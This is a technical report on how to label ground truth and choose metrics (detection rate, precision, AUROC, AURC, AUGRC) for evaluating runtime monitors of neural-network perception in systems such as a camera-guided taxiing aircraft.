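# Ground truth and metrics for evaluating perception error monitors

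## What a perception monitor does and how its alarms are counted

Many robots and vehicles rely on a perception module, a learned component (usually a neural network) that turns camera images or other sensor data into an estimate of where the vehicle is or what is in front of it. A controller then acts on the estimate. Neural networks make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence, and engineers cannot list in advance all the inputs that will cause them. A perception error monitor runs alongside the perception module, scores each output, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand over control.

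Researchers have proposed many monitors, and it is hard to tell which are good. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey the field in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and find that evaluation methods differ and experimental results conflict. Part of the difficulty is that, before getting any results, an evaluator has to decide which moments should have raised an alarm and how to turn the monitor's hits and false alarms into a number.

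### An aircraft that taxis by camera

A common test problem is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) describes a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at a constant 5 metres a second in a flight simulator, with a virtual camera on its right wing photographing the ground ahead. From each picture, a convolutional neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft and the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller adds the two estimates with fixed weights (0.74 for the distance, 0.44 for the angle) and turns the aircraft back towards the line, faster when the sum is larger.

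The controller has no other information, so if TaxiNet places the aircraft to the left of the line when it is really to the right, the controller steers it further to the right. An unnoticed heading error of 10 degrees carries the aircraft sideways at about 0.87 metres a second. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), an extended version of the same study, sets the failure limit for one simulated runway at 10 metres from the centre line. An aircraft drifting from the centre line at that speed would reach the limit in under twelve seconds if uncorrected. Boeing, which supplied an early version of the network to researchers at Berkeley, required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line at all times, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

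Some studies simplify the network's task by using discrete outputs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats TaxiNet as a classifier that picks one of a few positions, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the safe range of cross-track error into five buckets and that of heading error into three. Each output is then either right or wrong, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide how inaccurate an estimate in metres must be to count as an error.

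### Score, threshold, alarm and fallback

For each image, the monitor computes a numerical score, which should be high when the perception module's output is suspect. As one baseline, Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and used the variance of their estimates as the score. Their own monitor is a separate image classifier, whose score is the probability that the current image comes from a state from which the aircraft will leave the runway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, that combines several monitors. Three estimate the cross-track error by other means (satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional line detection in the image), and one checks whether the camera image is representative of the network's training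 data.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. An operator who lowers it gets more alarms, some of them deserved and some not.

An alarm is useful only if it triggers an action, which engineers call the fallback. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes the usual options, which are to hand control to a less capable but safer system, hand it to a human operator, or shift to a fail-safe mode. In the system built by Gupta and colleagues, each image that raises an alarm cuts the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres a second, and the normal controller resumes as soon as an image passes. The combined system ran at 25 cycles a second, so at one image per cycle, stopping the aircraft from full speed would take 500 consecutive alarms, or 20 seconds. The Collins Aerospace design uses the commands NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. Its designers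 wanted to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it there unnecessarily, so they included SLOW partly to give the network time to improve its estimate.

Those two aims conflict, and a false alarm can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Ferreira and colleagues point out that suddenly returning control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

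### Perception contracts

Some systems have a safety proof that relies on an assumption about the perception module. For an aircraft that uses a neural network for perception, engineers can write equations for the aircraft's motion and its controller, but they have none for the network, whose output depends on the sun, the clouds and the markings on the tarmac. The proof instead assumes a stated bound on the network's error, called a perception contract.

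Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the definition. A contract *M* assigns to every true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state and every environment under consideration, the estimate that the real perception module produces lies inside *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: if one takes the perception module out and lets the estimate be anything at all inside *M*(*x*), the vehicle still meets its safety requirement.

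Suppose a contract allows an error of half a metre in the cross-track estimate. The analyst proves that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for any sequence of errors within that limit. This part of the proof does not involve the neural network. If the network conforms to the contract, meaning that its estimates always stay inside the permitted set, every path the real aircraft can take is among those already proved safe. When an estimate falls outside the set, which is a contract violation, the aircraft may well be fine, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

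Li and colleagues learn the contract, and estimate how often the network conforms to it, from samples whose true state is known. They size the permitted set so that it contains a desired share of the network's outputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples, *n* = −ln δ / (2ε²), needed to keep the gap between the measured share and the real one within ε with probability 1 − δ. A gap of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 23,000 samples, and the guarantee holds only in conditions like those sampled. Even in those conditions, some violations are expected if the desired share is below 100%.

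The monitor cannot check the contract directly, because *M* takes the true state as its input and the vehicle does not know the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) make this point in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* and then use the contract in reverse. They infer from the estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and they let the controller act on the riskiest state in the set. In simulated cruise control, this preserved safety in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated it.

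### Alarms against positives

Evaluators test a monitor on a set of cases, which they label positive if the monitor should raise an alarm and negative if it should not. For each case, the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for an invented test of 10,000 taxiing images, 100 of them positive.

| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
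|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correct passes) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Textbooks call the four cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Four quantities follow from them:

- The detection rate is the share of positives that raise an alarm, here 90/100 = 90%. Other names for it are true-positive rate and recall. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%.
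- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of negatives that raise an alarm: 495/9,900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that fall on positives: 90/585, or about 15%.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positives: 100/10,000 = 1%.

It may seem odd that a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate should be wrong in about 85% of its alarms. The reason is the low prevalence. There are 99 negatives for each positive, and a small share of a large group outnumbers a large share of a small one. In general, with prevalence *p*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

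precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If the same monitor were run on a test set with 10% positives, its precision would rise to about 67%, so precision figures from different test sets are hard to compare. Accuracy, the share of all cases in which the monitor's decision was right, is a worse metric. It is just under 95% in the table, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

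How often false alarms occur also depends on the system's frame rate. At 25 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means more than one false alarm every second. Gupta and colleagues' fallback slows the aircraft by only 0.01 m/s for each one, but if the fallback were emergency braking, the aircraft could hardly taxi.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The table describes the monitor at one threshold. That threshold, with its detection rate and false-alarm rate, is the monitor's operating point. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that no case raises an alarm, and rises to the upper right, where every case does.

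AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 if every positive scores higher than every negative, and about 0.5 for a monitor that assigns scores at random. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counted as half.

A small example shows why the two readings agree. Three positives have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five negatives have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes fifteen pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all five negatives, the one at 0.7 outscores four and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so the positive scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, or 0.8. As the threshold falls from the top, the curve rises by a third at each positive and moves right by a fifth at each negative. The strip beneath each step to the right is as high as the share of positives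 that outscore that negative. The five strips have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, and each is a fifth wide, so their total area is also 0.8.

AUROC is popular because it needs no choice of threshold and is unaffected by the prevalence of positives in the test set, since each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within either the positives or the negatives. But the area includes thresholds at which nobody would run the aircraft, so a monitor with a higher AUROC is not always better.

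### Why ground truth is a choice

These quantities can be computed only after someone has divided the cases into positives and negatives, which the monitored system cannot do itself. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts perception with ordinary run-time checks, in which a program can measure the state and compare it with a rule. A vision module in operation has no true answer to compare its output with, so monitors must rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement with another sensor, a sudden jump in an estimate, or unusual activity inside the network.

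Unlike the monitor, an evaluator using a simulator knows the exact cross-track error, because the evaluator chooses the aircraft's position before rendering the image. Chakraborty and colleagues could render the same position in the morning, in the evening and at night, each under clear and overcast skies, and compare the network's estimate with the true value each time. For real-world images, a labelled data set provides the true values.

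Even when the ground truth is known, the evaluator must decide which errors count as failures. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a network with a numerical output always has some error, so defining a failure requires choosing an error threshold. The evaluator sets this threshold, which is separate from the one the monitor applies to its score. The size of the error may also be the wrong criterion, since Chakraborty and colleagues note that a vision error can be harmless for a stationary robot and catastrophic for a fast drone.

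The literature offers four candidate answers:

- Novel inputs: the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the input is unlike the training data, for instance on an afternoon image when the network has learned only from morning ones.
- Wrong predictions: it should raise an alarm whenever a classifier's output differs from the true class.
- Contract violations: it should raise an alarm whenever the perception error lies outside the contract's bound.
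- System failures: it should raise an alarm whenever the error leads the whole vehicle to break its safety requirement, as when the aircraft leaves the runway.

The same alarm can count as a hit or a false alarm, depending on how the evaluator defines an error. Suppose a network trained only on morning images receives one taken in the afternoon. The aircraft is 2 metres from the centre line, the network estimates 2.6 metres, and the controller brings the aircraft back without trouble. An alarm on this image is a hit if errors are defined as novel inputs, but a false alarm if they are defined as system failures. If they are defined as wrong predictions, the alarm is a hit when the evaluator puts a bucket edge at 2.5 metres, because the true and estimated distances then fall in different buckets, but a false alarm when the edge is at 3 metres. If they are defined as contract violations, the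 alarm is a hit when the contract allows half a metre of error and a false alarm when it allows a whole metre.

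## Counting novel inputs as the positives

An evaluator who uses the novelty label marks a case positive if its input comes from outside the distribution that produced the training data, and negative otherwise. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and a monitor designed to detect them an OOD detector. The label does not depend on the perception module's output, so an accurate estimate and one that is ten metres off get the same label for the same input.

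*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the label by whether an input could have come from the training distribution. The ideal monitor raises an alarm on every input that could not have, and on no others. Nobody can draw this boundary for camera images, so by convention evaluators count the test images that came with the training data as in-distribution, then make or collect further images and count all of those as novel.

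### Building the novel set

One way to obtain novel inputs is to use classes that the network never learned. The evaluator might test a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, on photographs of house numbers. Alternatively, the evaluator can withhold a few classes during training and use them in the test. The results depend heavily on how different the new classes are from the old ones. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) contrasts a dog-breed recogniser given a picture of a sofa with an insect recogniser given a rare species. In its tests on pretrained networks, every detector had a near-perfect AUROC on images from an unrelated data set, but AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 on five dog breeds held out from training.

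Evaluators can also create novel inputs by changing the conditions while keeping the same classes, which the literature calls covariate shift. They add noise to test images or brighten them, add rain in a simulator, or train on sunny road scenes and test on rainy and snowy ones. Each image's correct label is still one of the classes the model was trained on.

The last way is an adversarial change. An attacker computes an alteration too slight for a person to notice, intending to make the network fail with high confidence.

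Evaluators can get the labels wrong even when they use unseen classes as the positives. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents and measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 of random scores. The test counted memos as novel, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 on them. An audit of 24 standard pairings of data sets found a warning sign in only one, which Balachandran attributes to real similarity between the two sets, so the mistake seems to be a risk of tests that researchers build themselves. Standard sets can still contain mislabeled images, though. Bitterwolf and colleagues, cited by Balachandran, found that more than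 half of the images in some widely used novel sets showed objects from the known classes.

### Novelty as a stand-in for error

Engineers want to know about novel inputs mainly because they expect the perception module to get them wrong. The reasoning has two premises:

- The module is reliable on inputs like its training data.
- The module is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.

If both hold, a monitor that finds novel inputs also finds errors, and an evaluator can test it on novelty alone. Guérin and colleagues call novelty a proxy for error in this sense.

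Each premise controls one of the numbers from the previous section. Suppose a share *q* of all inputs is novel, and the module is wrong on a share *e*ₙ of the novel inputs and a share *e*ᶠ of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm on every novel input and on no other. If the evaluator then counts only actual errors as positives,

precision = *e*ₙ

detection rate = *q e*ₙ / (*q e*ₙ + (1 − *q*) *e*ᶠ).

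Precision is 1 only if the module gets every novel input wrong, and the detection rate is 1 only if the module gets every familiar input right.

### The perfect-detector experiment

Guérin and colleagues measured how far real networks fall short of this. They used three image data sets as familiar inputs: CIFAR-10, the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, and the house numbers. They paired each with nine novel sets, three with unseen classes, three with changed conditions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial changes from standard attack programs. Testing these 27 pairings on two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

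Because the novel images were already known, a perfect novelty detector could be simulated without building one. The simulated detector rejected exactly those images, and its rejections were then compared with the network's actual mistakes.

With unseen classes, precision was 1 in every scenario, because a network cannot correctly classify an object whose class it does not have. The median detection rate over the 18 unseen-class scenarios was below 0.93, so in most of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. The detection rate was lower still for changed conditions and adversarial changes, and precision was also much lower there because the networks still classified many of the altered images correctly.

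An error the monitor misses reaches the controller as if it were sound, while rejecting a correct output reduces availability, the system's readiness to deliver correct service. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a very good score for detecting novel inputs can give a false sense of safety, since even a monitor that scores 1 can still miss errors and reject correct outputs.

The unseen-class figure probably overstates how well the novelty label would capture errors in normal operation, because the benchmark contains so many novel images. The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used as their example misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. If a test contains as many unseen-class images as ordinary ones, a perfect novelty detector finds 94% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is from an unseen class, it finds about 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

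### Errors on familiar images

So the premise that the module is reliable near its training data has to hold very well, and for a hard task it may not hold at all. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 ordinary images of 79 runways it had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard, which required the drawn box and the true one to overlap by at least 70% of their combined area.

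Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an image can satisfy every operating condition the engineers specified while the network still fails to pick out the runway features it needs. A landing camera typically sees the runway from several kilometres away, when the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The paper does not measure how often such failures happen.

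Dario and colleagues also ran an actual novelty monitor on the 2,212 images. It computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is at the extreme of its range in the training data. Rejected images on which the network was wrong made up 4.1% of the test set, and rejected images on which it was right made up 15.0%. In this report's terms, the detection rate was about 20% and the false-alarm rate about 19%, so rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have worked about as well. A better detector than this simple one would raise fewer false alarms, but it still could not have found errors on images that were in no way unusual. The study is not an independent check on the perfect-detector experiment, since three of its five authors also worked on that experiment.

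### Where "novel" begins

When test conditions change, the evaluator has to decide how much change makes an image novel. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the ResNet's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. At a factor of 2, the images are plainly different from the training data. If the evaluator counts them as novel, the network's output is correct for about 80% of these positives. If the evaluator counts them as familiar, the negatives include images with about three times the normal error rate.

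The table applies the formulas above to this example and to two of the conditions in which Dario and colleagues tested their runway network. It assumes equal numbers of ordinary and changed images and a detector that separates them perfectly.

| Change | Error rate, ordinary images | Error rate, changed images | Detection rate on errors | Precision on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness factor 2 | 6.3% | 19.6% | 76% | 20% |
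| CIFAR-10, brightness factor 3 | 6.3% | 44.8% | 88% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness factor 4 | 6.3% | 62.1% | 91% | 62% |
| Runway, heaviest fog | 20.2% | 29.3% | 59% | 29% |
| Runway, heaviest noise | 20.2% | 81.6% | 80% | 82% |

Heavy fog affects the runway network much less than its novel appearance would lead a person to expect. The novelty monitor that Dario and colleagues used rejected about 95% of the foggy images, although the network had been right on most of them. Medium-strength frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the unaltered ones.

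In the auto-landing study by Li and colleagues, errors also did not consistently increase with distance from a reference condition. Their pose estimator failed in light close to the nominal setting when the sun's angle caused glare, but it worked in some much dimmer light, where the sun made up for the low ambient level. The nominal setting is one where the landing is known to succeed, and it need not match the training data, so the example applies to the premise only by analogy.

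Guérin and colleagues consider several ways to separate novel images from familiar ones. Two people can label the images and keep those that both call novel, but images that are hard for people are not always hard for a network. A geometric rule can count an image as familiar if it lies between training images, but in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images almost never do. Under that rule, only the training images themselves are certainly familiar. An evaluator can also call a set of images novel when the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. This rule is unambiguous, but it can't classify individual images, and it makes novelty depend on the network and the threshold. For example, the images with brightness factor 2 are novel at a threshold of 0.9 but familiar at 0.8.

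Recent papers disagree about whether images with changed conditions count as novel. *COOkeD* (2025), a study of detectors for image classifiers, counts only unseen classes as novel and treats images with changed conditions as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends the wider label, arguing that some changes ruin an image for its task and that discarding the output is then better than relying on the network to handle it. It concedes that no universal boundary separates these changes from the ones a network should handle, and therefore specifies beforehand which image faults a detector should find. An evaluator of a taxiing system would thus label a rainy runway image positive or negative depending on which convention they followed.

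The narrow convention leaves little to test in TaxiNet, which outputs a distance and an angle. Both have a true value everywhere on the runway, so an unseen class can hardly arise. Nearly all the novelty the aircraft will meet comes from changed conditions, where the label is least clear.

Improving a monitor's score on the novelty label can also make the perception module less accurate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that designers build image networks to give the same outputs when noise, lighting or position changes, so using those outputs to detect changed conditions works against the design. They tested a popular technique for improving novelty detection, which trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. Detection of unseen classes improved on most of their tests, but accuracy on known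 classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. They would often prefer a module that handles mild changes to a monitor that flags them.

### What the label has in its favour

An evaluator can label an image as novel by knowing where it came from, such as a rainy day or a simulator with the fog turned up, without knowing the true cross-track error. This saves work on footage from a real runway, where someone would otherwise have to survey the aircraft's position for each frame.

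Novelty labels are also independent of the model. When engineers retrain TaxiNet from different starting weights, it gets different images wrong, so an evaluator who labels by error has to relabel the test set. The novelty labels stay the same as long as the training data does, so several teams with different networks can share one test set. The drawback is the blind spot that the perfect-detector experiment exposed. *TrustLoRA* (2025), a study of failure detection, similarly describes novelty detection as accepting wrong outputs on known classes.

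A classifier is always wrong on an input from an unseen class, so an alarm on that input is always right. For example, a pedestrian classifier with no class for an animal cannot label that animal correctly, and no improvement to the network will change that unless the class is added.

Dario and colleagues add a precautionary reason. A novelty monitor does not account for how robust the network happens to be, so it rejects some good outputs under fog or noise. They accept this because such conditions are rare. If the heaviest fog made up 1% of operation, the wrongly rejected foggy images would indeed be only about 0.7% of all images. But the same monitor also rejected correct outputs on 15.0% of ordinary images, which occur every day.

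### When the evidence no longer applies

Despite these reasons, an alarm on a correct output is still a false alarm. One argument, based on the statistics behind a perception contract, does justify counting it differently.

Li and colleagues use samples to measure the share of estimates that fall within a contract's permitted set, averaged over a particular distribution of aircraft positions and lighting conditions. In the landing study, the measured share was 92.4%, with a margin of one percentage point, so the true share for that distribution is at least 91.4% with 99.9% confidence. This bound does not apply to other distributions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

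Their own data show how much the share can change. When they checked the same contract on the positions the aircraft passed through in 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of the estimates fell within it. In a second study, of a racing drone, the share rose from 72.4% on the original samples to 93.6% on simulated flights. Both increases were far larger than the sampling error of one or two percentage points that they had allowed for, and a decrease could be as large.

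Suppose a share *λ* of the images in operation comes from unsampled conditions and the rest from the sampled distribution. The guaranteed success rate then falls to (1 − *λ*) times its earlier value, because the module might fail on every image from the unsampled conditions. If *λ* is 10%, a guarantee of 91.4% falls to about 82%. If every image comes from unsampled conditions, the guarantee is zero, however many more samples the engineer collects from the sampled conditions.

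On this view, an alarm on an afternoon image is correct even when the network's estimate is accurate to the centimetre, because the engineer no longer has grounds for expecting the next estimate to be accurate. Evaluators should therefore count novel inputs as positives if they want to know whether the safety case still covers the current situation, but not if they want to know whether a particular estimate will mislead the controller. These two questions require different labels, and no choice of metric can reconcile them.

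The argument is about a distribution, which is a property of many images, and test designs often overlook this limit. A dim frame may come from dusk or from a passing cloud on an ordinary morning, and one cannot tell which from that frame alone. Techapanurak and Okatani make the same point about a surveillance camera whose picture deteriorates with age. The operator wants to know how accurate the network is on the latest images, can use many of them to judge, and cares little whether any one came from the old distribution. Most novelty benchmarks label individual frames, which suits this purpose badly.

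Novel inputs and perception errors also call for different responses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends monitoring for changes over several time spans, from the sudden failure of a warehouse's lights to the slow growth of plants around an agricultural robot. In the review, engineers can respond to a detected shift by retraining the network and its monitor and revising the safety case. That work takes days or weeks, whereas the fallback on a taxiing aircraft must act within seconds, so a monitor that suits one purpose may be poor for the other.

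## Counting wrong predictions as the positives

Under the error label, a case is positive if the perception module's class differs from the true class, and negative if the two agree. The label requires a classifier, such as the version of TaxiNet that picks one of a few position buckets, and a test set with known true classes. It doesn't depend on where the image came from, so an ordinary morning image is positive if the network puts the aircraft in the wrong bucket, and a foggy one is negative if the network gets the bucket right.

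Guérin and colleagues give a formal version. Let Ω be the function that assigns each input its true class, and let *f* be the network. The scope of *f* is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

*D*ᶠ = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

The ideal monitor raises an alarm on every input outside the scope and on no input inside it. Guérin and colleagues argue that evaluators should label inputs by scope instead of novelty. They show that even a perfect novelty detector misses errors, and add that a proxy makes sense only when the real quantity is hard to measure. Errors are easy to count on a labelled test set, because the evaluator can run the network and compare its predictions with the labels. They are harder to count on unlabelled footage from a real runway.

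The label also affects how engineers should build a monitor. Many monitors learn what normal inputs look like from the training images, but the ResNet in the study misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are not normal under the error label. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor with and without such images. Leaving them out takes no extra work and raised the average detection rate on errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77 over the 54 scenarios, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

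### How error prediction and novelty detection separated

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried to predict both whether a classifier will get a test example wrong and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the same score for both problems, the largest softmax probability. The softmax is a classifier's last step, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

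In detecting errors, this score had an AUROC of 97% for a network reading handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The networks were often confident when wrong, with an average probability of 80% for wrong predictions on CIFAR-10. The score worked because correct predictions tended to have even higher probabilities.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate. The monitor's area was larger on CIFAR-100 (62%) than on CIFAR-10 (43%), although its AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100. Much of the difference in area comes from the classifiers' error rates, because a monitor with random scores has an area equal to the share of errors. The CIFAR-100 network was wrong on 20.7% of its test images and the CIFAR-10 network on 5.0%.

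Separate research communities then took up the two problems and related ones such as uncertainty estimation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that these communities all say they aim to catch a classifier's wrong predictions, but test their methods with different labels and metrics.

### Each classifier makes its own test set

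Because the scope depends on the classifier *f*, two laboratories that use the same images but different classifiers test their monitors on different positives. This often happens within a single study too, because many monitoring techniques change how the classifier is trained, for example by adding a term to its training objective. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a technique that makes the classifier less accurate may raise the monitor's AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

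A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A test set has 1,000 images, 100 of them blurred. The monitor gives every blurred image one score, above its alarm threshold, and every clear image another, below it. These scores don't depend on the classifier, so the monitor raises the same 100 alarms in both columns of the table.

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 100 blurred images | 20 | 80 |
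| Errors on the 900 clear images | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 20/40 = 50% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 80/960 = 8.3% | 20/900 = 2.2% |
| Precision | 20% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Every metric of the monitor improves when the classifier gets worse, but the controller does not benefit, because in both cases it receives 900 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

Some metrics are especially easy to inflate this way. Jaeger and colleagues note that the area under the precision–recall curve, with errors as the positives, is usually highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

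### Scoring the classifier and the monitor together

One could report accuracy next to AUROC, but then a reader has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. The usual way around this comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. It uses two quantities:

- Coverage is the share of all cases on which the monitor raises no alarm, so that the output goes through.
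- Selective risk is the share of wrong outputs among those that go through.

Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually risk as well. The risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010, plots one against the other over all thresholds. The area under it is AURC, and lower is better. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the *N* outputs from the most to the least trusted, finds the error rate *R*ₖ among the first *k*, and averages:

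AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, where the last term is the error rate over all *N* outputs.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the coverage at random.

In the example, the monitor accepts only clear images up to 90% coverage, where the selective risk is 20/900, or 2.2%, for both classifiers. Above 90%, it also accepts blurred images, and the risk rises to 4% for the strong classifier and 10% for the weak one at full coverage. AURC is 0.0231 for the strong classifier and 0.0262 for the weak one, so the strong classifier now correctly ranks above the weak one.

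Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric for this reason, using ConfidNet as an example. ConfidNet is a monitor that adds a small network to a trained classifier to estimate the probability the classifier gives the true class. Its developers reported a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this but found that dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had a lower (better) AURC, clearly on CIFAR-100 (0.0670 against 0.0727) and barely on CIFAR-10 (0.00523 against 0.00532).

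Tied scores need care in all these calculations. A very accurate classifier's largest softmax probability is so close to 1 that a computer may round it to exactly 1, and the monitor cannot rank images with this same score against one another. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding on about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images for one network in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The monitor's AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic.

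### The criticism of AURC

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They include three of the four people who had recommended it in the earlier paper. They accept selective risk at a fixed threshold, since a patient whose scan the system has accepted only wants to know how often accepted scans are wrong. But they object to averaging it over thresholds. At low coverage, selective risk is calculated from very few accepted cases, so a single error among the most trusted outputs has a very large effect.

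Suppose three monitors each rank 20 outputs, with rank 1 the most trusted. Monitors P and Q watch a classifier that makes two errors, and R watches one that makes three.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 1 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| Q | 90% | 10 and 11 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| R | 85% | 9, 10 and 11 | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

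P and Q separate errors from correct outputs equally well, yet P's AURC is two and a half times Q's. R has a less accurate classifier and a lower AUROC than P, but a better AURC. Almost all of P's AURC (0.180 of 0.182) comes from the error at rank 1, which makes the selective risk 100% at a coverage of 1/20, 50% at 2/20, and so on.

The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose. They define the generalised risk as the number of wrong outputs that go through divided by the number of all cases, where selective risk divides by the number of accepted cases. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is AUGRC. It gives the share of all cases that are undetected errors, averaged over coverages. It depends only on accuracy and on the monitor's AUROC for errors:

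AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and the monitor trusts it more than the right one. It improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises with the other fixed. The table shows that this is not true of AURC. In the blurred-image example, AUGRC is 0.012 with the strong classifier and 0.015 with the weak one.

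AURC and AUGRC both give the most weight to an error at rank 1, which a safety engineer might defend because hardly any threshold would catch it. AUGRC gives that error nearly twice the weight of one at rank 10, while AURC gives it nearly five times the weight. AURC's extra weight comes from coverages of a few per cent, where the monitor rejects almost everything and a vehicle would hardly move.

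When Traub and colleagues compared 13 monitoring scores on six data sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Both metrics remain in use. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC, while *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports AURC, AUROC and selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

The error labels are only as accurate as the class labels they are based on. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a classifier that answers "cat" is counted as wrong, and a monitor that accepts the answer is counted as missing an error.

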